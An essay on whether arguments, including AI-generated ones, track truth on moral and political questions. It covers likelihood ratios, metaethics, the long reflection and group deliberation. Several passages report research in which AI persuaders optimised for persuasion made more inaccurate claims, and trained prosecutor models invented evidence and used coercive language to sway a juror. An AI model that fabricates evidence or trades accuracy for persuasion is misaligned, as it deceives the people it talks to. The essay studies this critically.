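# Persuasion and truth in moral and political questions that no one can check

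## What it means for a process of argument to select for truth

People settle many moral and political questions by arguing about them. Legislatures, ethics committees and philosophy departments consider the reasons for competing positions and come to accept some positions and not others. Any procedure that does this is a *process of argument*, whether people or machines supply the reasons and whether people or machines judge them. It selects for truth if true positions are more likely to be accepted than false ones.

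It is hard to find out whether a process of argument selects for truth on questions of value. Mathematicians can check a proof, and a forecast event either happens or doesn't, so people in those fields can check whether the arguments that convince them lead to correct answers. Nobody has a comparable check on how much the interests of animals count, or on how to weigh a future person's welfare against a present person's. People also disagree about what would make an answer to such a question true.

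*Persuasion* means changing what someone believes or values by communication, whether or not the change is towards the truth. Some writers use the word more narrowly, such as Simon (2026), who in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* reserves it for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and distinguishes it from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. The wider sense suits this problem better, because a sincere argument that states all its reasons can still be wrong. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, measure persuasion in the wider sense as the listener's degree of belief in the speaker's preferred claim after the exchange minus the degree of belief before it, regardless of whether the claim is true.

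Testing whether persuasion and truth go together usually requires an *answer key*, a set of correct answers known independently of the process being tested. Machine-learning researchers call this ground truth.

### Tracking the truth

The idea that beliefs can "track" the truth comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who wanted to say what separates knowledge from a lucky guess. On Nozick's account, as summarised in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nozick, Robert (1938–2002)* (1998), a person knows a proposition p if four things hold:

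1. p is true.
2. The person believes p.
3. If p were not true, the person would not believe it.
4. If p were true, the person would believe it.

Conditions 3 and 4 require the belief to track the fact, which means changing with it across situations close to the actual one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* gives a version in which Nozick also ties condition 3 to the method by which the person came to the belief. The test therefore already applied to ways of forming beliefs as well as to believers.

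Sherrilyn Roush later replaced the "would" clauses with probabilities. In *Knowledge, Evidence, and Naked Statistics*, Roush requires a high probability both that the person believes p given that p is true, and that the person does not believe p given that p is false. Arló-Costa (2006), in *Tracking Truth*, a review of Roush's book of that name, reports that Roush sets the threshold for both at 0.95. Arló-Costa also objects that conditional probabilities obey a different logic from Nozick's conditionals, which makes the replacement "a change of theme".

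A process of argument is *truth-tracking* if it is more likely to accept a claim when the claim is true than when it is false. This is looser than either account because it sets no threshold of 0.95 and doesn't imply that people who adopt the output thereby know it to be true.

Part of this looseness is unavoidable. Many philosophers hold that if the claim that slavery is wrong is true at all, it is true in every possible situation. There is then no nearby situation where slavery is permissible in which to test whether the belief goes away. Probabilities do not obviously help, because, as Arló-Costa points out, Roush's definition stops working when the condition has probability zero. Considering many different moral claims together avoids the difficulty. If some are true and some false, one can ask what fraction of the true claims and what fraction of the false claims a process accepts, without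 imagining that any single claim has a different truth value.

### The long reflection

The question matters most for the *long reflection*, a period proposed by the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord in which a secure humanity would work out what is valuable before taking irreversible steps. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) places it second of three stages. Humanity first reaches "existential security", when the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low. It then reflects, and only afterwards sets about achieving its potential. In a passage quoted in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, a critique by the economist Robin Hanson, Ord wants people to be "sufficiently confident in the broad shape" of their aims before each step that could lock in the future. The usual example of such a step is settling other star systems, and Ord also gives genetic changes to human biology.

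The EA Forum's *Long reflection*, an entry in an online reference work for the effective altruism community, gives estimates of how long a long reflection would take, from "centuries (or more)" to perhaps a million years. Past moral errors motivate the idea. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay defending a version of it, observes that a civilisation which had reached the stars a few hundred years ago might have taken slavery with it.

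The EA Forum entry records an objection that almost eliminating existential risk would itself require large, irreversible decisions about global governance, space and human enhancement. Those are the decisions the reflection was supposed to inform. If the objection is right, people will have to rely on processes of argument sooner, and with less practice, than the three stages imply.

AI could make the proposed reflection much faster. *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that AI-assisted thinking might at some point get further in a few years than humans would in 1,000. AI also changes who produces the arguments. MacAskill thinks it would be reckless to tell powerful AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. He prefers that they do moral philosophy and offer arguments while people keep the final judgement, at least to begin with. People would then filter the arguments by accepting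 whichever ones convinced them.

*Can AI do philosophy?*, by Bentham's Bulldog, gives perhaps 60% odds that AI systems could in principle discover the right answers to important moral questions. But it says the biggest part of the challenge is that the answers can't be verified, and it allows that careful reasoning might only make beliefs more coherent, which would leave someone with bad starting points consistently wrong.

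### A filter with two rates

A process of argument can be treated as a filter that accepts some positions and rejects others. Two rates describe it: the chance that it accepts a true position, and the chance that it accepts a false one.

Suppose 100 candidate positions go through a filter, and 10 of them are true. The filter accepts 60% of the true positions and 20% of the false ones, which makes 6 true and 18 false. A quarter of the accepted positions are true, compared with a tenth of the original 100, so the filter does track the truth, although it is mediocre.

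Suppose someone optimises the arguments for persuasiveness by repeatedly keeping those that win agreement and discarding the rest. The two rates could change in quite different ways.

| | Chance of accepting a true position | Chance of accepting a false one | True positions accepted | False positions accepted | Share of accepted set that is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimising | 60% | 20% | 6 | 18 | 25% |
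| Both rates rise | 95% | 90% | 9.5 | 81 | about 10.5% |
| The rates move apart | 90% | 10% | 9 | 9 | 50% |

If the acceptance rates for true and false positions both rise, the filter accepts nearly everything, about 90 positions, and the share that is true is barely higher than among the candidates. If the rates move apart, perhaps because there are better arguments to be found for true positions, the filter accepts only 18 positions, fewer than at the start, but half of them are true. In this example, the process that wins more assent is worse at selecting for truth.

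What fixes the result is the ratio of the two rates. In odds form:

odds of truth among accepted positions = odds of truth among candidates × (chance of accepting a true position ÷ chance of accepting a false one)

The candidates start at odds of 1 to 9. The original filter has a ratio of 3, which raises the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. A ratio of 9 gives even odds, while a ratio of 95 to 90, about 1.06, barely changes them. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio, and Barnes (2006), in comments on Roush's book, describes it as a natural measure of how strongly a piece of evidence supports a hypothesis. Here, the evidence is that the process accepted the position.

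The share of a process's conclusions that are true can be misleading on its own. Roush discusses an example, originally from the philosopher Jonathan Adler, of a factory where one widget in a thousand is defective. Smith approves every widget without looking. Jones uses a detector that errs three times in a thousand. Out of a million widgets, Smith makes 1,000 mistakes and Jones about 3,000, so Smith's beliefs are more often true. But Smith passes all 1,000 defective widgets, while Jones passes only about 3. Smith approves good and defective widgets at the same rate, so Smith's ratio is exactly 1. Smith's high accuracy comes entirely from the quality of the widgets, and a moral debate among people who already hold mostly sound views could have a good record for the same reason.

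A filter with a high ratio can still reject most true positions. One that accepts 9% of true positions and 1% of false ones also has a ratio of 9 and also yields an accepted set that is half true, but it rejects 91% of the true positions. A long reflection that worked this way would be trustworthy about the few positions it endorsed but would miss most of the truths it was meant to find.

Running the filter again helps only if the second pass doesn't just repeat the errors of the first. If the errors are independent, two passes through the original filter, each with a ratio of 3, give a combined ratio of 9. If both panels of judges fall for the same attractive fallacy, the second pass adds nothing. At a ratio of 1.06, even independent passes do little. Reaching even odds would take about 41 of them, and by then roughly one of the ten true positions would be left.

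### Arguments in bulk

AI affects both sides of the odds equation. Its simpler effect is on the candidate positions. If a system adds 900 plausible false positions to the original 100, the unchanged filter accepts 6 true positions and 198 false ones. The true share falls from 25% to about 3%, even though nobody has become more gullible.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI systems against elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, in text conversations about UK policy. The AI systems moved opinion by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. They wrote 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the AI was limited to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Its advantage seems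 to have come from the quantity of information it provided, which is a reason to worry about any process of argument that lets the side presenting more information win.

Optimisation also acts on the rates, though the evidence for this is mixed. In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a model generated at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and sent the one that a second model predicted would persuade most. For the open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The researchers also estimated that 29.7% of factual claims would be inaccurate under the most persuasive combination of conditions, against 16.0% on average. The false claims may not have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to fabricate, it made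 more inaccurate claims but persuaded no better, which suggests that the errors came with the large number of claims, though listeners absorb them either way. The fact-checkers graded only these claims and not the 707 policy positions they supported, because there was no answer key for the positions.

Wei and colleagues tested the optimisation pressure more directly. They trained small language models to play the prosecutor in historical criminal trials, and rewarded them almost entirely for how far another model, playing the juror, moved towards conviction. When the juror began sceptical, invented evidence rose from about one claim per game to more than six. Logical appeals also went with larger shifts in belief, as did misrepresentation and coercive language. The reward did not distinguish between these methods, so training could settle on whatever worked and was easy to find. Human jurors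 might catch more of the inventions than the model did.

Optimising for persuasion can also make a judge more accurate. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) selected strategies for AI debaters purely by win rate. The strategies that won more often also led the judge to more correct answers on a reading test.

Large effects are harder to find in everyday settings. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, sees no evidence so far that AI persuasion works outside experiments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which covert arguments about a universal basic income barely changed participants' views. A single open conversation had ten times the effect. These results should be more reassuring about elections than about a long reflection, whose participants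 would choose to hear the arguments.

### Measuring the ratio

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) came close to measuring the ratio. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued either for it or against it. Fact-checks, which served as the standard of truth, rated 91% of the theories false. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when arguing against, a difference well within chance. Shifts in belief are not acceptance rates, but if we use them as a stand-in, the ratio was about 1.

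Two details complicate that. Of the people whom the model argued out of a theory, 16% shifted by 40 points or more, compared with only 7% of those it argued into one. If a process counted only shifts that large as acceptance, the same conversations would give a ratio above 2, so the ratio depends on the threshold its designers choose. In a later study, where researchers told a standard model to use only accurate arguments, the average shift towards the theories fell to 4.6 points, while the shift away from them stayed near 11.

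That remedy worked because the model could tell, well enough, which factual claims were accurate. An instruction to use only correct moral premises would require the model to tell similarly well which ones are correct, and no fact-checker could confirm that it can. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai suspects that defending against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, the problem of how philosophical reasoning arrives at right answers, and that this could take decades.

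Anyone who has to design or judge such a process before then must first say what a right answer to a question of value would be, since otherwise the chance of accepting a true position has no meaning. Next, they can separate the checkable parts of a moral dispute, such as its factual premises, from the rest, and measure how often the process accepts true positions and how often it accepts false ones on questions with known answers. Whether a good ratio between these rates carries over to questions of value has to be argued separately. Without known answers, they can still test whether the process can argue equally persuasively for opposite conclusions, whether its judgements are consistent and stable, whether agreement among its participants is evidence of anything, and how the method would have fared on past changes in moral opinion. Only then can they decide how far to rely on the result,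 especially for irreversible steps.

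## Deciding what would count as a right answer

Suppose that after a long reflection, people conclude that they may not use pigs in medical experiments. Whether they are right depends on what, if anything, would make that conclusion true. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that the pig question has a single correct answer. Different value systems lead to different answers, and people could extend even one value system to this case in several ways. Other philosophers think there is a correct answer and that everyone now alive might be wrong about it.

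Theories of what moral claims mean and what could make them true belong to *metaethics*. Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, sorts them by four theses:

1. We should take moral language literally.
2. Moral claims express beliefs.
3. Some moral claims are true.
4. Those truths do not depend on anyone's mind or language.

Moral realists accept all four. Emotivists such as A. J. Ayer, who thought moral talk expresses feelings, reject all four. Error theorists reject the third, and relativists and constructivists reject the fourth.

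### Moral realism

The fourth thesis needs careful wording, because many antirealists also think that a person can be mistaken about what is valuable. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) therefore defines realism strictly, as the view that at least some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including those we would have after reflection. A realist can accept that Hitler's depravity depended on what he valued, but holds that it did not depend on what anyone, including Hitler, thought or would ever think about it.

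Realists disagree about what moral facts are. Thomas Nagel, Ronald Dworkin, T. M. Scanlon and Russ Shafer-Landau are *non-naturalists*, who think that moral facts do not reduce to the facts that science studies. *Naturalists* think that moral facts are natural facts, much as water is H2O.

Schechter's *Five Kinds of Epistemic Arguments Against Robust Moral Realism* breaks a strong non-naturalist realism into seven theses, two of which bear directly on processes of argument. One is that a community's moral beliefs could be largely wrong. The other is that the moral claims we believe, at least after discussion, are true considerably more often than chance would predict, where chance means drawing a moral view at random from all those at least as coherent as ours.

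For a realist, selecting for truth means what it does in astronomy. The facts are there before anyone argues about them, and a good process is more likely to accept claims that match them. Everyone could agree and still be wrong. If two runs of the reflection reach opposite conclusions about the pigs, at least one run has failed, but with only one run, there is no contradiction to reveal a mistake. A realist who trusts the conclusion of a single run needs some reason to think that human moral judgement is connected to the moral facts.

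### Street's evolutionary argument

Street argues that realists cannot supply that reason. The argument goes as follows:

1. Natural selection has greatly influenced what people value.
2. If realism is true, the pressures of selection either had some relation to the moral truth or had none.
3. If they had none, most of our moral beliefs are probably false, and reflection can't repair them.
4. If they had some relation, it must be that selection favoured ancestors who grasped moral truths.
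5. That is a scientific hypothesis, and a better one explains the same beliefs without mentioning moral truths.
6. Realists must therefore accept either a far-reaching scepticism or a poor scientific explanation.

Street supports the first step by observing that people across times and cultures tend to think they owe more to their own children than to strangers and that they should repay kindness. The opposite judgements, such as that someone's kindness is a reason to harm them, are logically possible but rare. Chimpanzees seem to show related tendencies in grooming and sharing food. Natural selection presumably acted on older inherited inclinations, which then shaped moral beliefs, rather than on the beliefs themselves, which vary mainly with culture and upbringing. If humans had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs they did not father, our considered opinions about infanticide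 would probably be different. Street concedes that the evolutionary details are speculative and makes the argument conditional on their being roughly right.

The third step matters most for a long reflection. Street compares a moral tradition shaped by selection to a boat that sets out for Bermuda and goes wherever the wind and tides push it. It might arrive, but only by luck. The obvious objection is that people can steer by reasoning about their values and revising them. Street answers that people can assess a moral judgement only by relying on other moral judgements. If selection has contaminated all of them, it has contaminated the ones people use to check the rest.

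A reflection of this kind keeps whatever fits its starting judgements. If those judgements have no connection with the truth, its acceptance rates for true and false positions will be about the same, however long it runs.

People sometimes reason their way out of a tendency that natural selection probably favoured. Many, for example, have come to reject the idea that outsiders deserve worse treatment than members of one's own group. They seem to have corrected for selection's influence, but if Street is right about reflection, they did so by relying on other judgements, perhaps about fairness or suffering, that are suspect because selection influenced them too.

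A realist can instead say that selection did track moral truth. Derek Parfit suggested that humans may have been selected for their ability to respond to reasons, as cheetahs were selected for speed. Street's rival "adaptive link" account holds that a moral judgement works rather like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Our ancestors' judgement that they should return favours led them to do so, and that helped them whether or not the judgement was true. Street prefers this account because it assumes less and makes clear how the judgements helped. A predator can eat someone who fails to notice it, but nobody has explained how an irreducible moral truth could harm those who missed it. The adaptive link account also explains the bias against outsiders. A realist who thinks that bias is mistaken can hardly explain it as a perception of moral truth.

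Naturalists seem better able to explain how we could know about value, since our ancestors could have noticed natural facts about it as they noticed fires. Street thinks this only postpones the difficulty, because a naturalist who is also a realist must say that one set of natural facts is the moral one whatever anyone's attitudes are. That naturalist must then explain how evolved creatures came to pick out the right set.

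### How well the replies work

Street concludes that realism is false. Realists have challenged several steps of the argument. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) defends the tracking hypothesis by arguing that the three main objections to it are flawed.

In a reply that Schechter summarises, David Enoch proposes that survival is good. Selection "aims at" survival and reproduction, so he argues that the inclinations it gave us, and the moral beliefs that grew out of them, tend to point towards things that really are good. He doesn't claim that selection favoured people for perceiving moral truths. Philosophers call this a *third-factor* account because the value of survival links the beliefs to the truths, although neither causes the other.

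Enoch's reply starts from a moral premise, that survival is good, but the dispute is about whether we are entitled to such premises. Koon describes an alien species, the Transarcturians, who feel strongly that certain regions of their planet are forbidden. Visiting scientists conjecture that those regions were once radioactive and that selection gave the aliens an instinct to avoid them. The radiation is long gone. Koon thinks that once the aliens learn this, they can no longer justifiably believe the regions are forbidden. Yet they could copy Enoch's reply and argue that it is right to stay out, that selection made them inclined to stay out, and that their inclinations therefore match the truth, though few people would find that argument reassuring.

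A requirement of independence rules the copy out. Koon relies on *calibrationism*, roughly the view that we should trust a source of judgements only as far as independent evidence supports its reliability. Koon's evolutionary argument includes the premise that no other faculty free of similar doubts can confirm that our moral sense is reliable, which is the problem of the missing answer key. Koon suspects that any evolutionary argument of this sort will be hard to defend against third-factor replies unless it includes the independence requirement.

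A great deal depends on how strictly we apply the demand for independent evidence. Koon contrasts the moral sense with vision, where we would expect evolution to favor accuracy. But biologists learned about evolution partly by looking at things, so even this case for trusting vision relies partly on vision. Vision also has a record of many successful predictions and agrees with the other senses, support that the moral sense lacks. A Harvard course handout, *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), describes another worry, that if Street's argument defeats realism about reasons for action, it may also defeat realism about reasons for belief, a result many philosophers consider absurd. If the argument does defeat both, what counts as a good argument would also depend on our attitudes, and the problem would extend well beyond ethics.

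In *Unexceptional Moral Knowledge* (2022), Timothy Williamson denies that moral knowledge faces any special obstacle. Critics point out that someone raised in a slave-owning society might have thought slavery acceptable. Williamson replies that someone raised among flat-earthers might have thought the earth flat, and nobody concludes from this that we don't know it is round. He holds that knowledge requires *safety*, meaning that the believer does not hold a false belief in any sufficiently similar case. He argues that a society of contented slave-owners is too different from ours to count as a similar case.

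This seems right about slavery, but it helps less with the questions that would occupy a long reflection. Williamson is writing about the moral knowledge that ordinary people have before they theorise, and the argument assumes that there are moral truths. On the pig question, or on how to weigh future people against present ones, anybody could easily have come to believe the opposite by taking a different seminar, so safety is much harder to establish.

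Williamson points out that we are usually more confident that a particular poisoning was wrong than we are of any general principle that implies it was wrong, because principles tend to have exceptions. A process of argument that accepted only verdicts it could derive from principles would therefore discard some of its best evidence.

Schechter, who is tempted by realism, finds most of the arguments against moral knowledge unpersuasive, but considers one by far the most pressing: realists find it hard to explain why our moral beliefs would be reliable at all. I would put the upshot for realists this way → 

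a realist has good grounds for trusting a process about slavery, and much weaker grounds for trusting it where moral opinion is new or divided.

### What people would want under better conditions

Idealised-attitude theorists avoid Street's problem by holding that what is right or valuable depends on what people would want or approve of if they were better informed or thought more clearly.

Roderick Firth proposed in the 1950s that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine everything involved, and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. David Lewis defined values by our own desires instead, so that something is a value if we would desire to desire it when we had imagined it as fully as possible. Michael Smith appealed to what we would want if we were fully rational. He expected fully rational people to converge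 in what they want, and accepted that if they would not, there are no moral facts of the kind we take there to be.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition* applies the same idea to AI. The designers of a powerful AI system would have it work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. The system would then act on those wishes where they agreed, instead of following a list of values its designers had given it.

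On these views, a process selects for truth if its conclusions tend to be ones the idealised people would accept. A long reflection could be an attempt to carry out part of the idealisation by giving real people the information and the time.

The evolutionary argument no longer applies, because on this view our evolved attitudes help determine what is valuable, which leaves no coincidence to explain. A drawback is that a creature with alien but coherent values makes no mistake. Street discusses Peter Railton's view that a person's good is what that person would desire to desire with full information. Suppose this makes long life part of Ann's good. It would stop being part of her good if her attitudes changed so deeply that she would no longer care about it even with full information. A persuader who could change people that deeply would therefore be changing what is good for them rather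 than misleading them about it.

A theorist can prevent this by tying the standard to the attitudes people have now. Street doesn't count that as realism, because other communities could just as justifiably tie it to their own. A designer would still be wise to record whose attitudes set the standard, and on what date, before any persuading begins.

Idealised attitudes also seem easier to investigate than independent moral facts. Bentham's Bulldog argues that AI systems could more easily find out what we would care about in some counterfactual setting, because it is verifiable. One could predict what a group will think about the pigs after six months with the relevant evidence, then give them the evidence and six months to test the prediction. But Bentham's Bulldog adds that no such experiment could verify that morality consists in our idealised attitudes. Someone who claims to know that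 it does is already claiming to know something unverifiable.

### Choosing an idealisation

The six-month experiment also has a definite answer only because somebody chose the six months and the evidence. Carlsmith, who has described an idealised-attitude view as a best guess about metaethics, argued in earlier writing that such choices are value judgements with no neutral way to settle them.

We could choose an ideal judge of the time by finding whoever most reliably gets it right. We can't choose an ideal form of moral reflection that way, because on these views there is no right answer until we have chosen one. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist may call it brainwashing before reading it but would call it an insight afterward. What that person "really" values depends on whether ideal reflection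 includes reading the novel, and either answer would seem fine to the person who held it.

Full information is the most natural standard, and Carlsmith finds it the most compelling. But people might end up with different values depending on the order in which they learned things. Someone who knew everything would also hardly be human. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate machinery for reasons the original Carlsmith cannot be made to understand. It is unclear whether the original should defer to this version or prefer a world of happy puppies. People also cannot use facts alone to resolve a conflict between a cherished intuition and an elegant principle.

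Perhaps people's current views about how to reflect should decide what counts as a right answer, though many people have no settled view. Those who do may reasonably come to doubt their method when it tells them to give up something they love. Relying instead on the views they would have after idealisation is circular, and almost any process can lead people to endorse it afterwards. For example, brainwashing someone into devotedly making paperclips could also make them grateful for the brainwashing.

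All reasonable idealisations may reach much the same conclusions. Even if they don't, Carlsmith thinks they may agree on a good deal. Hardly any plausible idealised version of a person would want to spend their life eating bricks, so a person who did that would be making a mistake. This is enough for a process to rule out some answers, but not to pick a single answer to the pig question. Carlsmith ends up treating idealised selves as advisers we may choose to follow, with no final authority over us.

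AI makes the choice harder to avoid. In the later essay, Carlsmith describes an AI system that can foresee that people will answer a question differently depending on how it explains the question. "What people would endorse on reflection" then has no definite meaning until someone says which explanation is fair. That depends on what counts as manipulation, and Carlsmith thinks our understanding of this is quite underdeveloped.

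### When a fair procedure makes the result right

Some philosophers put the procedure itself at the centre. John Rawls distinguished three ways in which a procedure can relate to a just result:

- When one person cuts a cake and chooses last, we know what a fair division is, and the procedure reliably produces it.
- In a criminal trial we also know what the right result is, namely that the court convicts the guilty and only the guilty, but no procedure guarantees it.
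- In a series of fair bets, no independent standard says who should end up with the money. Whatever distribution results is fair because the betting was fair.

Rawls called the last of these *pure procedural justice* and used the idea to argue that the right principles of justice are those people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Jürgen Habermas held that a moral norm is valid only if everyone affected could agree to it in a discussion where all can speak, no one is coerced, and only the better argument carries weight.

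These are *constructivist* views, on which the procedure constructs the right answer instead of discovering it. If these views are correct, the ideal procedure accepts every right position and no wrong one by definition, so its perfect likelihood ratio isn't evidence of anything. A designer can only ask how closely an actual debate resembles the ideal one. Exclusion, threats and deception would count as failures. A large imbalance between the speakers, like the one between the AI systems and the human debaters whom Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared, might also count as a failure, even if everything the speakers said were true.

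But someone has to say which procedures are fair, and why. If fair procedures are the ones idealised people would choose, the difficulties Carlsmith raises apply again. If they are the ones that tend to give good results, then there is already a standard for good results apart from the procedure, and the procedure doesn't make its results right.

### Correctness and legitimacy in politics

David Estlund has built a theory of democracy on that last point. Political decisions can be judged on their legitimacy as well as their correctness, because a government needs the right to enforce a law even on people who think it is mistaken. On a purely procedural account, a law is legitimate because everyone had an equal say in making it, whether or not it is correct.

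Estlund objects that tossing a coin also treats everyone equally. A proceduralist can answer that voting takes people's opinions into account and a coin toss does not. But drawing one ballot at random would also take opinions into account, and give every voter the same chance of deciding. If we would still rather discuss the matter and then count all the votes, it is probably because we expect that to produce better decisions. "Better" has to mean better by some standard that does not depend on the procedure.

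Estlund's own view, *epistemic proceduralism*, combines the two considerations. A democratic decision is legitimate if it comes from a procedure that tends to do better than chance by the independent standard, and if people can see this without accepting a premise they could reasonably reject. A wrong decision can still bind people, as an honest jury's mistaken verdict binds a court. Estlund denies that having an independent standard means the wisest should rule, because being right does not by itself give anyone authority over others, and people can reasonably disagree about who the wise are. The same would apply to an AI system that was better at ethics than any of us.

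A long reflection could meet only one of these standards. It might reach a true conclusion that nobody has the right to impose, or a binding one that gives little evidence of the truth. Unlike the pure proceduralist, Estlund also has to show that a procedure beats chance, which requires at least some cases where the right answer is known. Estlund uses disasters that nearly everyone wants to avoid, such as famine and genocide, but extending a good record on those to more contested questions takes a further argument.

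### Expressivism and error theory

Expressivists such as Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard think a moral judgement expresses an attitude or a plan. Someone who judges that experiments on pigs are wrong is, roughly, planning not to carry them out and disapproving of those who do.

Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, argues that even if moral facts exist, as realists claim, and we know them, we still have to decide what to do. Suppose we know that we ought to kill one person to save five. Clarke-Doane describes another property, *ought-twin*, with its own facts, and we also know that we ought-twin not to kill the one. We still have to decide which set of facts to act on. It doesn't help to add that we ought to follow the ought-facts, because we also ought-twin to follow the ought-twin facts. Learning more facts of either kind would not end the deliberation.

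A realist may answer that knowing what one ought to do already settles what to do. Clarke-Doane replies that if this "settling" is one more fact, it too has a counterpart under alternative concepts. If it is a commitment, expressivists are right that a commitment settles what to do. Some realists will probably not accept this, but the argument shows that even if long reflection were perfectly reliable, people who accepted its findings would still have to decide what to do.

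Expressivists can still talk about truth. On Blackburn's approach, calling a moral claim true is little more than endorsing it, and worrying that one is mistaken is worrying that an improved version of one's outlook would reject the claim. Someone who says that a process selects for truth is then partly making a moral statement, because they are endorsing how the process changes people's minds. One can test that statement by asking whether participants changed their minds for reasons they respect, such as learning a relevant fact, or for reasons that would embarrass them, such as tiredness or flattery. People with different standards may disagree about the result, and no neutral party can settle the disagreement.

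Error theorists, following J. L. Mackie, agree with realists about what moral claims mean but think that nothing in the world makes them true. On their view, every claim that something is good, or that someone has a duty, is false. If all the candidate positions are of this kind, none is true, so the chance of accepting a true one is undefined, and so is the likelihood ratio. A process that selected for truth would reject them all. People might still want help working out what they care about and how to live together, but they would have to judge that help by a standard other than moral truth.

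### What disagreement between two runs would mean

A designer need not be certain which position is correct, but the same evidence should be read differently under different positions. Suppose two groups go through the same reflection, and one concludes that experiments on pigs are wrong while the other concludes that they are permissible. A realist will say that at least one group is mistaken. An idealised-attitude theorist may agree, or may say that the idealisation leaves the question open. For a pure proceduralist, both results might be right, just as two evenings of fair betting can have different winners. Estlund could call both decisions legitimate and at most one correct. An expressivist has to decide which group to side with, and an error theorist thinks the group that found the experiments wrong is mistaken.

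If the designer chooses among these readings after seeing the results, almost any result can pass as a success. It is safer to write down in advance what would count as failure.

| Position | What selecting for truth means | What would show failure |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | Accepting claims more often when they match facts that hold whatever anyone thinks | Contradictory conclusions, or evidence that the judgements have no connection with the moral facts |
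| Idealised-attitude views | Accepting what people would accept under specified better conditions | People reach a different conclusion when those conditions actually hold |
| Pure procedural views | Following the procedure that makes results right | Coercion, exclusion, deception or another breach of the procedure |
| Estlund's view, for politics | Beating chance by an independent standard, in a way people can accept | A record no better than chance where answers are known, or reliance on premises people can reasonably reject |
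| Expressivism | Changing minds in ways that we endorse | Changes of mind that the participants' own standards condemn |
| Error theory | Rejecting every claim that something is good, bad, right or wrong | Accepting any such claim |

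## Separating what can be checked from what cannot

Most moral disputes include some claims that people can check, whatever their view of what makes a moral claim true. Two people who disagree about medical experiments on pigs may disagree about how often such experiments lead to treatments, which researchers can find out. They may also disagree about how much a pig's pain matters compared with a patient's, which researchers can't measure. A designer who separates these claims can send the factual ones to people who know how to test them and use argument only for the rest.

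Psychologists who study group discussion draw a similar line. Patrick Laughlin placed group tasks on a scale. At one end are *intellective* tasks, whose answer a member can demonstrate to the others, such as finding the area of a circle of radius 5. At the other end are *judgemental* tasks, such as awarding a prize for the best painting, where members may reasonably disagree about whether originality matters more than technique. *Demonstrability* is how far someone who has the right answer can show others, by standards they share, that it is right. Laughlin and Ellis proposed in 1986 that it depends on four conditions:

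1. The group shares a conceptual system within which the problem has a solution.
2. The group has enough information to reach that solution.
3. Members who cannot solve the problem know enough to recognise a correct solution when they see one.
4. A member who can solve it has the ability, motivation and time to show the others.

A question can have a right answer that nobody can demonstrate. Sunstein (2005) describes a study in which people judged whether others were lying. They were right 48% of the time before discussing it and about as often afterwards. Whether someone lied is a fact, but nobody in the group could show it. Moral realists can say that many moral questions also have right answers that nobody can show. For a pure proceduralist, ethics is more like a painting prize, where the jury's decision makes one painting the winner.

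Some tasks are only partly demonstrable. Collins's *Group deliberation* describes a card game in which players try to discover a hidden rule such as "8s only". They pick cards one at a time and learn whether each fits. If a 3 of clubs fits, anyone can show that "8s only" is wrong, but several other rules may fit every card so far, and no player can show which is correct. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared groups of four with four people working separately on such problems. The groups matched only the second-best individual at finding correct rules, but they matched the best individual at avoiding rules that the evidence had already excluded. Argument might likewise be good at discarding false moral positions without being especially good at finding true ones.

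### When the right answer wins

Researchers describe a group by how many members must start with an answer before the group adopts it. Under "truth wins", one correct member is enough. Massolo and Traversi explain in *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types* that a majority model requires two-thirds of the members to agree already. Earlier research found that the easier it is to demonstrate the right answer to a problem, the fewer supporters that answer needs.

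The best-known example is the Wason selection task. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must decide which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. Most choose E and 4, or just E. The answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could. Only 10% to 20% of people solve it alone, but in a 1998 experiment by Moshman and Geil, 70% to 80% solved it after discussing it in small groups.

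The correct members may have persuaded the others with a good argument or just by sounding more confident. In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier tried to separate these explanations. They gave 42 students in Paris short problems with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. Each student then read a printed argument from an earlier participant, with no tone of voice or claim of certainty. Students with a wrong answer switched in 18 of the 40 cases where they read an argument for the right one, while students with the right answer switched in none of the 35 cases where they read an argument for the wrong one.

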